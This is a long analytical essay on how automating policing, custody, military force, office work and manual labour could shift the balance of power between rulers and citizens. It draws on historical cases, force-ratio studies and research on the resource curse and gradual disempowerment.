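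Guarding an empty border and carrying supplies are the next most automated tasks, although both still need people to repair the machines and respond when they fail. Taking ground is harder to automate. Robots can attack a trench, and sometimes keep enemies away from it, but armies still rely on infantry to search it and stay there. Controlling prisoners and crowds is the least automated, because rulers want these people to obey, which takes more than the ability to shoot at them.

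No army has yet reached the fourth stage, in which nobody is in a position to refuse. A ruler who wants only to bombard people from a distance already needs far fewer soldiers than before, perhaps a few thousand crew members and the people who supply them. Most of those soldiers would have to live among the population afterwards, and their families might be in the towns they were told to attack. If software picked the targets, pilots would lose the chance to recognise a street, and a ruler could fill the remaining jobs with people from another region or country.

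## Can machines arrest, guard and occupy?

Machines can already do parts of an arrest, but none in regular use can complete one if the suspect resists. In July 2016, a man who had shot dead five police officers in Dallas took cover in a college building. Police used a bomb-disposal robot that had no way of taking him alive. They drove it close to him and detonated explosives on its arm, killing him.

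Arresting or guarding a person is harder than destroying a target because the person has to end up alive and under control. An army can accept many misses from cheap drones, but a failed arrest may leave the suspect free, injured or dead.

### Six steps in an arrest

| Step | What machines can do in 2026 | What still takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Match faces and number plates to a list | Checking doubtful matches |
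| Approach | Follow a suspect in the open | Getting through a locked door or over a wall |
| Restrain | In a few cases, knock someone over or fire a net | Handcuffing someone who struggles |
| Search | Scan for metal | Going through pockets and clothing |
| Transport | Drive a willing passenger | Getting an unwilling one into the vehicle |
| Detain | Lock doors, watch cells, patrol corridors | Separating fighters, searching cells, treating injuries |

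Tokson describes Chinese patrol robots that scan faces in public places and follow any wanted person they recognise until the police arrive. Other robots knock suspects over or fire a net at them, but an officer would still have to untangle and handcuff the suspect.

Even identification, which machines do best, creates work for people. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces a day, ten of which belong to wanted people. If the software finds nine of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other faces, it raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Somebody has to check the alarms or stop about 100 innocent people. In Colorado in 2020, a number-plate reader wrongly flagged a car as stolen, and police held a mother and her children at gunpoint, according to Asia Times.

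Restraining a person is hard for a robot because it must control how hard it presses, as it must when writing on a whiteboard. A struggling person's arm also moves unpredictably, and a machine strong enough to hold it could break it. Searching a prisoner requires feeling through loose clothing, and robots handle loose cloth badly even when it isn't being worn.

### Robots on patrol and in prisons

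Wheeled robots have directed traffic in Hangzhou, in eastern China, since May 2026. They spot e-bike riders without helmets and politely tell them to put one on. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports the manufacturer's claim that 15 robots there have issued more than 170,000 warnings, or roughly 110 per robot per day. The company also says that helmetless riding has fallen by more than 40%, but Reuters could not verify that figure. Riders can ignore the robots because human officers still enforce the rules, as Popa (2026) notes in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*.

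Police robots have had less success in the United States. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cites a count of at least 21 security robot systems deployed there in a decade. One of the best known, a 400-pound cone on wheels, began patrolling a New York subway station in 2023 with a police officer beside it. The city withdrew it within months. The Department of Homeland Security is reportedly talking to makers of humanoid robots about using them to patrol the Mexican border, but any contracts are some way off (Wilkins, 2026, *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*).

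Prisons should suit robots better than streets do, because they have fixed routines, level corridors and doors that a control room can lock. In 2012 South Korea tested a wheeled robot guard in a prison in Pohang. It was meant to look for signs of violence or self-harm and let officers talk to inmates from a distance. Its developers stressed that it would not subdue anyone.

Singapore's newer prison robot lets officers use some force remotely. The Electronic Times' *교도소 관리하는 '교도관 로봇'…원격으로 수감자 제압 가능* (2026) describes a 510-kilogram machine that patrols by itself and sends video to a control centre. If a fight breaks out, an officer can send it to the scene, give orders through it, and use its irritant spray or powerful acoustic device. That might stop the fight, but staff would still have to separate and treat the inmates.

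Singapore hopes to have a humanoid robot working alongside its police, prison or rescue officers by 2028. AsiaOne's *Home Team aims to deploy first humanoid robot alongside officers by 2028* (2026) lists cell searches and yard checks among the possible uses. The minister who opened the development centre said the aim was to augment officers, not replace them, but added that the country was short of workers. Robots could therefore fill posts that would otherwise go to new recruits. A robot that could reliably patrol day and night might remove the need for several officers, even if it never physically handled inmates.

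Software that works in one prison may also fail in another. The ICRC's *Outsourcing humanity* (2025) warns that an algorithm trained on one group of prisoners may give misleading results about people from a different culture, and that tools built for high-security prisons may not suit prisoners of war, who have different legal rights.

### Punishment without an arrest

A government can avoid many arrests by punishing people through their records. Speed cameras have done this for decades, and Canada did something similar when it froze protesters' bank accounts. Asia Times reports that a self-learning system at the Dutch tax authority wrongly penalised thousands of families, ruining some, and that faulty automated screening has stopped people in the United States from travelling.

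These penalties work best on people who have a registered car, a bank account or a passport to lose. They do little to someone who lives on cash and is already in hiding. The machines that issue them also need protection, because a camera can photograph someone spraying paint on it but can't stop them. In January 2019, during the "yellow vest" protests, France's interior minister said vandals had put nearly 60% of the country's speed cameras out of action.

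### Surrendering to a robot

Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to machines, a step toward custody without human guards. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position with drones and explosive ground robots. The survivors gave up when another robot approached their ruined dugout (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*). Drones escorted them to Ukrainian lines, where they became prisoners.

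In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a robot with a machine gun. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* describes them walking up one by one, taking off their gear and lying on the ground. The article calls the robot autonomous, but Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says a person was piloting it remotely.

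In both cases the prisoners did the parts of the capture that robots can't do. They came forward, disarmed themselves and went where the machines directed them, presumably because they expected to die otherwise. People still had to take charge of them. When Russians surrendered to another armed robot near Huliaipole, the Ukrainian soldiers behind it led them into captivity, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). The captor must then give every prisoner food, shelter, medical care and protection, as Lieber Institute's *Surrender as a Weapon* explains.

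Such surrenders are rare. Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that unmanned systems had led more than 100 Russians to surrender during the winter, a tiny number compared with those killed or wounded by drones. Soldiers under fire also have a strong reason to want to be captured, unlike protesters or burglars.

### Drones against crowds and gangs

Drones can disperse a crowd without touching anyone. Israel used them to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching towards Delhi, some of whom flew kites to tangle the drones' propellers. The farmers didn't get through, but they camped at the state border for 13 months, until police from neighbouring Punjab detained their leaders and cleared the camps with bulldozers.

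Since March 2025, a Haitian government task force has used explosive drones to attack the gangs that hold most of Port-au-Prince. The strikes killed hundreds of people that year, including at least eight children in a single attack in September, but gangs still controlled most of the capital at the end of 2025. The drones could kill gang members and make their leaders hide, but the police had too few officers to move into gang areas and stay there.

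### Twenty per thousand

To occupy a hostile city, a ruler needs people to patrol, guard, search and arrest all at once. The usual benchmark is 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 200,000 for a population of 10 million. It comes from James Quinlivan, an American defence analyst. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argued that the number depends on the size of the population, not the number of insurgents, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary people where they live.

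| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| United States, ordinary policing | 2.3 |
| American zone of Germany, after the Second World War | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India, 1990s | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland, over 25 years | About 20 |

Even brutal campaigns needed a large force. In Punjab, where critics accused the security forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, India still used about 115,000 people.

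The evidence for the figure of 20 per 1,000 is thin. Quinlivan based his conclusions on just 13 cases, according to *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (Dupuy Institute, 2016). Peter Krause notes in *Troop Levels in Stability Operations* (MIT Center for International Studies, 2007) that only two of them succeeded at that level, while Germany, Punjab and the Dominican Republic became stable with far fewer troops. France had more than 20 per 1,000 in Algeria and still lost control.

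A larger study gives the benchmark some support. Kneece's *Force Sizing For Stability Operations* describes an analysis of 41 conflicts, which put the chance of success at 50% with 16 troops per 1,000 people and 75% with 40. For 10 million people, those ratios mean 160,000 and 400,000 troops. A standard logistic curve through the two points gives about a 55% chance at the supposed minimum of 20 per 1,000. The study also counted a conflict as a success if the government's side only avoided military defeat. The benchmark is therefore useful as a rough order of magnitude, but a ruler could not rely on it to plan an occupation.

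An analysis published by the U.S. Army finds that an occupier needs fewer personnel in total if more of them are local. Local recruits speak the language and recognise strangers, but they may be the least willing to shoot at their neighbours.

### Which posts could surveillance remove?

Krause explained in 2007 that the ratio was high partly because soldiers' eyes and ears were still the best way to gather intelligence. Cameras, drones and software that searches phone records could now do much of this work, so many of the soldiers at checkpoints and on routine patrols might no longer be needed.

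There are no reliable figures for how an occupying force divides its time, but an invented example shows the limits of automation. Suppose a third of the 200,000 people mainly watch, a third guard fixed sites, and a third search, arrest and detain. If machines replaced 80% of the watchers and half of the guards, about 113,000 people would remain, or 11 per 1,000 inhabitants. Even if machines replaced all the watchers and guards, 67,000 people would still be needed to search, arrest and detain. They might have more work, because better surveillance would lead to more suspects.

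Ground robots could take over some patrols, but most still need remote operators, and soldiers can climb and wade past obstacles that stop wheels and tracks, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes.

Xinjiang, in western China, is the best real test of whether surveillance reduces the need for police. Tokson describes digital checkpoints that track members of the Uyghur minority by their faces, and phone apps that alert the police to Quran verses. While the government was building this system, it advertised about 90,000 security jobs in a single year, according to Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. That is almost four jobs for every 1,000 inhabitants, more than the total number of police per 1,000 people in the United States. The government was also detaining people on a huge scale, which takes guards. The hiring took place around 2017, and fewer people might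 be needed to watch the screens with today's software, but the software could not run the detention camps.

Surveillance also can't supply everything an occupier needs to know. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes selective violence, which punishes people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes them for where they live or who they are. Selective violence requires local information, and armed groups mostly get it from neighbours who inform on each other. They inform only where they feel safe from revenge, so a force normally has to control a place before it can learn who its enemies are. Some informers lie to settle private feuds.

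Phone records and cameras could weaken this limit, because they can show who met whom without an informer's help, though they are less good at showing why. A man who visits a suspected insurgent every week could be a courier, a cousin or a plumber. Software might get this right more often than a frightened neighbour does, but if the occupier acts on its output without checking, the errors will look like indiscriminate violence to the people who suffer them.

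### When soldiers will not shoot

An occupier or dictator who needs many people to control a crowd gives each of them a chance to refuse. In February 1986 crowds in Manila surrounded rebel soldiers to protect them from President Ferdinand Marcos's forces. Colonel Braulio Balbas of the marines received repeated orders to shell the rebels' camp. He replied that he was still positioning his guns and looking for maps. He never fired, and Marcos fled the country the next day.

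A single refusal is easier to overcome. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party replaced and imprisoned him, and the same army helped kill hundreds of people, perhaps many more, that June.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded much more often when members of the security forces changed sides. The defections may not have caused all of those successes, because soldiers also abandon rulers who are already losing.

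Being close to the crowd may also restrain soldiers. When troops tried to seize South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, staff and lawmakers blocked doorways and pushed them back. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, and he pointed it at her. Tokson recounts that she asked him, "Aren't you ashamed of yourself?" and he backed down. This is good evidence that shame can keep a confrontation from escalating, but weaker evidence that soldiers will refuse orders, since a soldier who holds his fire isn't disobeying unless he was ordered to shoot.

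Tokson argues that automated forces would feel no such shame and would do as ordered. With today's machines, an operator still sees the crowd through a camera and could refuse to attack it. But dropping tear gas from drones takes a few dozen operators instead of a few thousand riot police, so a ruler could choose the most loyal operators and keep them far from the crowd.

### Could robots hold a mine or a city?

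A ruler whose machines can kill but not arrest might still hold territory by killing anyone who resists. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that states may become able to produce weapons without popular support, and that robots may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. The author notes that rulers have long recruited enforcers from a different ethnic group so that they would be readier to use violence, and thinks autonomous weapons would give rulers the same advantage on a larger scale.

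One commenter replied that the hard part of an occupation is getting people to accept the government as legitimate, which robots do no better than riflemen. On this view, no number of robots could secure even a mine against a truly hostile population unless the occupier was willing to kill or displace nearly everyone. Another commenter answered that a ruler whose robots could run the mines and build more robots would not need the population's acceptance. A third thought the two agreed about how occupation works but disagreed about how willing a ruler would be to kill.

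A good example for the first side is Panguna, one of the world's largest copper mines, on the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea. In late 1988 landowners on the island began sabotaging the mine, blowing up the pylons that carried its electricity from the coast. The company closed it in May 1989. The government badly needed the revenue but could not reopen the mine despite years of fighting.

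Drones would make such a mine easier to defend. Six drones, evenly spaced around a 60-kilometre loop and flying at 60 kilometres an hour, could pass over every pylon on a 30-kilometre line at least once every ten minutes. But a drone that finds a man beside a pylon at night can't question him. The occupier has to let him go, kill him without knowing whether he is a saboteur or a farmer, or send people to arrest him. Machines could greatly reduce the number of guards, but the occupier would still face the choice that the commenters were arguing about.

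Some governments have removed people they didn't need. Between 1968 and 1973, Britain expelled the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, probably fewer than 2,000 people, to make way for an American military base on Diego Garcia. Officials let food supplies run down and stopped islanders who had gone abroad from returning. Britain was a democracy, so the ruler the second side describes is not far-fetched. But the islanders were few, unarmed and easy to isolate, whereas the people of a large city live among the power stations, pipes and railways that the ruler wants to keep.

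Another commenter objected that modern wars rarely aim at occupation, since an attacker may be satisfied with destroying a country's missiles and air defences. This is fair for wars between states, but it doesn't help a ruler who wants to govern a city. One participant suggested bargaining, which might help because a population that can wreck a resource has something to trade. In 2009 Nigeria offered an amnesty and monthly payments to militants whose attacks had cut its oil production, and output recovered.

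### Threats as a substitute for custody

Rulers could also try to control people by threatening them, without arresting or killing many. In a simple model, a person obeys if (*q* − *f*)*L* > *B*, where *q* is the chance of being punished for resisting, *f* is the chance of being punished despite obeying, *L* is how bad the punishment is, and *B* is what resisting is worth to that person.

Suppose resisters have a 30% chance of being punished and obedient people have a 5% chance, so resisting adds 25 percentage points to the risk. If the ruler starts bombing whole neighbourhoods and the risk to obedient people rises to 25%, resisting adds only five points, and the punishment would have to be five times as bad to deter as many people. This is close to Kalyvas's explanation that indiscriminate violence often backfires because obeying does little to keep people safe.

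Good surveillance raises *q* and lowers *f*, so it could make threats work with far fewer police. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. Some of the people who stopped protesting may have given up, but others may have switched to resistance that cameras don't detect, such as working slowly.

Threats are also better at stopping people from doing things than at making them do things well. A drone can see whether somebody has broken a curfew, but it can't tell whether a technician is lying when they say that a turbine needs another week of repairs.

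Electronic ankle tags already confine people without guards. A tag alerts the authorities when its wearer leaves home, so the state doesn't have to provide a cell or meals. But people stay home mainly because they expect the police to come for them if they leave. A ruler could replace those police with armed drones. If a tag then failed and a drone killed someone who had never left home, the neighbours would have less reason to stay home themselves.

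## What does each order do to citizens' leverage?

Rulers can keep people at home with threats, but they have usually needed people's active help too. According to one family of theories, rulers gave up power to ordinary people because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and workers. If so, the order in which machines remove these needs determines who can still bargain with a ruler, and for how long.

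### Why a ruler would give soldiers the vote

A government can force men into an army, but it can't easily check whether each of them is fighting hard. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, argue that the rich people who control the government therefore have to offer conscripts a reward. In simplified form, a conscript fights hard if *qR* > *c*, where *R* is the value of the reward, *q* is the chance of getting it, and *c* is what fighting hard costs him. Suppose *R* is 100 and *c* is 40. If soldiers think there is only a 20% chance that the rich will keep a promise to share out wealth after the war, the promise will fail, because the expected reward is only 20. Giving soldiers the vote is a more believable reward, because poor voters can go on taxing the rich long after the war.

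The model predicts that rulers extend the vote only when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, they would rather risk losing a war than make concessions. If it is very large, soldiers can believe even a promise of money, because the rulers will badly need them again. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, and later the German Empire, built a welfare state but did not become a democracy.

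*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) is the best test of the link between armies and votes. It covers 1,371 country-years since 1817 in which some men still lacked the vote, and records 47 extensions of male suffrage. In countries that had conscription and were at war, the chance of an extension was 11.9% a year. It was 2.3% with conscription in peacetime and about 1.5% without conscription, whether or not there was a war. Over a four-year war, those rates imply about a 40% chance of an extension with conscription and 6% without.

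The effect is large, but it rests on only 47 extensions, split among four situations. It is also narrow, because conscription did not make countries more likely to become democracies overall and did not prevent coups. Chile's armed forces used conscripts to overthrow an elected government in 1973.

Germany shows how these findings fit together. Ingesson and colleagues count it as a success for their theory because all men over 25 could vote from 1871, while Ticchi and Vindigni count it as a country that failed to democratise. Both descriptions are accurate, because German men elected a parliament that could block laws, but the emperor chose the government.

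Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilising for mass warfare also led people to demand higher taxes on the rich, to share the burden of war more fairly. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, their later book shows that universal male suffrage does not explain these taxes. So when rulers needed people in wartime, those people won higher taxes on the rich, which the vote alone had not given them.

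### Taxpayers and oil states

A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay, but one funded by oil does not. The Dish's *The Resources To Prevent Democracy* (2014) reports that the political scientist Michael Ross found no country with a high income from oil and gas that had successfully become democratic since 1960. But oil did not turn existing democracies such as Norway and Canada into dictatorships.

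Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time instead of comparing them with each other, and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with less democracy. Part of the disagreement may come from the periods studied, because foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries until the 1970s, so oil could do little to free rulers from relying on taxpayers. Even since then, the effect looks modest in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* concludes that changes in oil income explain very little of the change in Russia's political system since 1985.

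Rulers who do not need tax revenue can differ widely in how they treat their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes Oman's spending to its ruler's fear of revolt. Omanis received hospitals and schools, but they did not gain the power to replace the sultan.

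### What AI would change

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between explicit ways of steering a state, such as voting, and the implicit influence people have because the state cannot function without them. They think much of citizens' influence is implicit, and that losing it would weaken the explicit kind. The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. It might be comfortable at first, with less crime and better public services, while citizens became less and less able to change how they were governed.

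Drago and Laine call their version of the argument the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that economists associate with oil. They expect it to be worse, because AI will not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still needs. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Revenue sources would be a useful measure of how much a government depends on its people, but a poor guide to how it will treat them, since Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries.

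Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." Citizens could not easily protect themselves by banning the robots, Binder argues, because their country could fall behind one that allowed them. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and therefore far more weapons. Binder does not think disempowerment is inevitable, because the same machines could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. But people who had lost their leverage would depend on someone else to decide to use the machines that way.

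### Needed but powerless

Many rulers have needed people without giving them any power. In 1860 nearly four million enslaved people in the United States grew most of the cotton that made up over half of the country's exports. A reply to *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* objects that accounts of a fair historical bargain between workers and the powerful leave out slavery, indentured labour and Ford's violence against trade unionists.

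The Soviet Union also needed its workers and soldiers, yet its citizens had little power. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* tries to explain this by arguing that a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold essential work. Soviet citizens could fight and withhold work, but the state watched and censored their communications, so they struggled to coordinate. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any powerless group can be said to have lacked coordination.

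Military technology doesn't fully explain the rise of mass democracy either. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, three or four centuries before mass democracy.

Some people also gained the vote when rulers did not particularly need them. New Zealand gave it to women in 1893, in peacetime. India's 1950 constitution gave it to every adult, although most were poor farmers who paid little direct tax, and the army was made up of volunteers. Indians' refusal to cooperate with the British helps to explain independence, but not why leaders who had already won it chose universal suffrage. Von Knebel lists other possible causes of democracy, including greater equality and mobile wealth. The rich have less to fear from poor voters if those voters want less redistribution, or if wealth can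 be moved abroad.

A ruler's dependence on people is therefore neither necessary for democracy nor enough to produce it. But it seems to make concessions more likely, especially when many people can withhold something the ruler urgently needs. AI would remove one support for citizens' rights, possibly the most important one, but not all of them at once.

### Four orders compared

In the table, "force" means both destructive and custodial coercion unless otherwise noted. The durations are rough and assume that AI and robots keep improving.

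| Order | Who can refuse for longest | What refusal costs the ruler | How long this lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, factory, force | Soldiers and police | Control of the streets, and perhaps office | Until machines can arrest and guard people |
| Office, force, factory | Manual workers | Lost production, but little risk of overthrow | For most, 8 to 13 years after robots have the skill |
| Destructive force first | Officials, manual workers and police | The ability to govern, though not to bomb | Years for officials, probably longer for the others |
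| All three close together | Every group, briefly | Almost everything at first, then very little | A few years |

**Office, factory, force.** Once machines run the offices and factories, citizens can influence the ruler mainly through the people who carry weapons. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government cannot do too much harm to the population its security forces come from. In the earlier example of a city of 10 million, about 113,000 security personnel remained after partial automation. If each had ten close relatives in the city, more than a million residents would have a close relative in the security forces.

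But soldiers have their own interests. The ruler could pay them well out of the machines' output or recruit them from elsewhere, and they could also seize power themselves. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Citizens who relied on soldiers to refuse orders would have little to offer them in return.

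**Office, force, factory.** A ruler whose police are obedient machines could break up strikes by human workers without worrying that the police might change sides. In June 1962, workers in the Soviet city of Novocherkassk went on strike over food prices and pay. General Matvei Shaposhnikov refused to send tanks against them, but other troops opened fire and killed about 26 people. With automated forces, there might be no one to refuse such an order, and the ruler would not need to look for other troops.

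Even so, the Soviet government rushed food to the city and kept the state price of meat unchanged for almost three decades, partly because it feared another revolt. Manual workers under this order might win similar concessions, though they would be much less likely to win the right to replace the ruler. Hungry or resentful people work badly, and a ruler cannot easily detect every careless repair.

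**Destructive force first.** With armed drones alone, a government would still face most forms of non-cooperation. The troops who put Wolfgang Kapp in power in Berlin in 1920 had guns but couldn't run the trams or make civil servants obey, and drones would not have solved either problem. Drones would, however, weaken the bargain between rulers and mass armies, since a government that can fight with a few thousand drone crews has less reason to reward millions of conscripts. Most countries already let all adults vote, at least on paper, so people might instead lose other wartime concessions, such as higher taxes on the rich.

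In *War by Other Means*, Severini (2026) argues that military leverage would pass from citizens to the companies that make the machines. During the recent Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over the subscription for controlling drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. Severini thinks nationalising such companies would not solve this, because much of their value lies in staff who could leave.

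These engineers could refuse to build weapons on moral grounds, as conscripts can refuse to fight. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme, after its employees protested. The programme continued with Palantir, so the protest had little long-term effect on the government. Another commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* hopes that skilled drone pilots will become a class so large that governments need to please it, like the heavy infantry of ancient Athens. That could happen for a time, but engineering and piloting are both largely cognitive work, so this class might not last as long as the Athenian one.

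**If all three are automated close together**, clerks, drivers and soldiers would all have a reason to resist at once, while each group could still do harm by refusing to work. When automation is staggered, people whose jobs are safe may welcome cheaper services and do nothing for those who have lost theirs. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect technology to do, so conflict could peak before the machines are in use.

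Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect economic and political pressures to make it hard to organise. Jedlička relies mainly on historical analogies, which show that a backlash is possible but not that it would succeed. If all three functions were automated within four years, voters in many countries would have only one national election in which to respond, and a frightened government might use the conflict to justify emergency powers.

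### Do manual workers keep their leverage during the gap?

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that office workers already depend on other workers' leverage. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikes in the remaining 20% can paralyse the country. On this view, an accountant has some power over the government because lorry drivers and dockworkers can stop the economy. Replacing the accountant with a machine would do little to reduce that power until machines could also replace the drivers and dockworkers.

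The essay is less hopeful about people who move into jobs where customers value human contact, such as fitness instruction and craft brewing. They might earn a good living, but few people outside the business would suffer if they went on strike. Care work is an important exception. On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Iceland's women stopped paid work, housework and childcare for a day. Fathers had to take children to work, many businesses closed, and parliament passed an equality law the following year. But the strike was disruptive partly because employers needed the fathers. If machines did most other jobs, parents could stay home with their children and the economy would carry on.

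AI could also make strikers easier to replace. In the earlier example, 500 workers can close a port, which loses $10 million each day it is closed. If replacements need 60 days' training, the employer would lose $600 million before the port reopened, or $1.2 million per striker. If step-by-step instructions from AI cut the training to five days, the employer would lose $50 million, or $100,000 per striker. Many displaced office workers would also accept lower pay than the strikers.

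AI cannot shorten every kind of training that much. It can tell a former accountant which bolt to loosen on a power line, but the accountant still needs practice to do it safely at the top of a pole. Skilled tradespeople could even gain leverage during the early robot boom that Binder expects, because a builder who knows how to connect a data centre to the grid would be hard to replace.

Governments can defeat even highly skilled strikers if they are willing to accept long disruption. In August 1981, President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who were striking illegally. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff kept a reduced schedule of flights going, and the government took years to rebuild the workforce. A ruler who expects robots within a few years has an extra reason to hold out, because the replacements will not need training.

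Automating office work could also make strikes harder to organise. Reading messages, mapping friendships and spotting likely leaders are cognitive tasks, so AI can do them long before robots can load a ship. Manual workers might then remain essential but be unable to coordinate, much as Soviet workers were.

Workers with leverage also have to be willing to use it for others. The shipyard workers of Gdańsk, in communist Poland, did so in August 1980. Two days into their strike, management offered them a pay rise and many began to go home. Workers from smaller firms, including a tram driver, pleaded with them to keep striking, because nobody would listen to tram drivers alone. They did, and at the end of the month the government agreed to allow independent trade unions throughout the country.

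It is therefore reasonable to hope that workers in some essential trades will protect everyone during the gap, but not that manual workers in general will. The hope is weakest for jobs that a newcomer guided by AI through an earpiece could learn in a week. A few thousand workers whose skills take years to learn could still stop an economy, but they might settle for better pay and a promise to keep robots out of their own workplace.

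### Turning temporary leverage into lasting rights

Britons who gained the vote during the First World War kept it after conscription ended. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in February 1918 parliament gave the vote to practically all men over 21 and to women over 30 who met a property requirement. The electorate grew from under 8 million to over 21 million. Ingesson and colleagues attribute the women's gain mainly to their work in support of the war. Conscription ended in 1920, and women gained the vote on equal terms with men in 1928.

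The right to vote lasted partly because the new voters were a majority, so a party that wanted to take their votes away would first have had to win an election among them. But Britain also still needed them as workers and taxpayers, so the case shows only that rights can survive the loss of one kind of leverage, not the loss of all of them.

Poland's workers lost what they had won in 1980. Their union, Solidarity, grew to about 10 million members, but it had no say in choosing the government and no control over the army. On the night of 12 to 13 December 1981, the authorities cut telephone lines, arrested thousands of activists and imposed martial law. Miners at the Wujek colliery resisted, and police killed nine of them. The government banned the union in 1982.

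Solidarity got a second chance because the government still needed people to work. New strikes in 1988 helped push the government to negotiate, and Solidarity won partly free elections in 1989, when the Soviet Union was no longer willing to intervene. If robots had replaced the miners and shipbuilders before the 1988 strikes, those strikes would have been far less of a threat.

These cases suggest that people with temporary leverage should ask for a lasting share in decisions before they ask for money. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens, or units of text, that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. The paper exaggerates the danger by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on that claim.

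A government can find it easier to cut a tax or a payment than to take away people's votes, even in a democracy. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half to protect the state's budget, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could vote against the politicians responsible at the next election, but people who received a similar payment from a ruler they couldn't vote out would not have that option.

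### Can elections and law survive without economic need?

Pensioners are the most familiar example of people who have political power even though employers and armies don't need them. They vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their incomes. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, though pessimistic, considers it possible that institutions will protect everyone else in the same way, because nobody who has a job or a weapon wants chaos. But pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so their example doesn't clearly show what would happen if hardly anybody worked.

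Norway is a better test, because it discovered its oil after it had become a stable democracy. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A commenter on their essays objects that Norway differs from a country like the Congo in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. Norway also still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and conscripts soldiers. It therefore shows that a democracy can survive when the state depends less on its citizens, but doesn't show whether one can survive when the state hardly depends on them at all.

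*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes civil society, the rule of law and established political parties as a "protective belt" around democracy. Independent groups organise people, courts limit arbitrary punishment, and parties turn complaints into attempts to win office. It expresses doubt that the belt would hold if the underlying balance of power changed. A court has no army, so its rulings bind a president only if the people or machines that carry out orders also obey the court.

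Legitimacy, the belief that a government has a right to rule, could still be useful to a ruler with machines. People who accept a government pay their taxes, report crimes and don't sabotage pylons, even when nobody is watching. One commenter in the debate about occupation argues that large protests can force any government to choose between conceding and, in effect, occupying its own country, and guesses that governments lose such struggles 5% to 20% of the time. This guess isn't based on data, but even a small chance of losing everything could persuade a ruler to compromise. Cheaper surveillance and custodial robots would reduce both that risk and the value of willing obedience.

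Powerful people also have reasons to keep elections and courts. The owners of rival AI companies would need some way to settle disputes, and a politician who can lose office safely has less reason to fight to keep it. These reasons apply even if the powerful don't need ordinary citizens, but they also apply to elections in which ordinary citizens can't vote. Venice elected its head of state for centuries, and from the early 1300s almost everyone who took part in choosing him belonged to a closed group of noble families.
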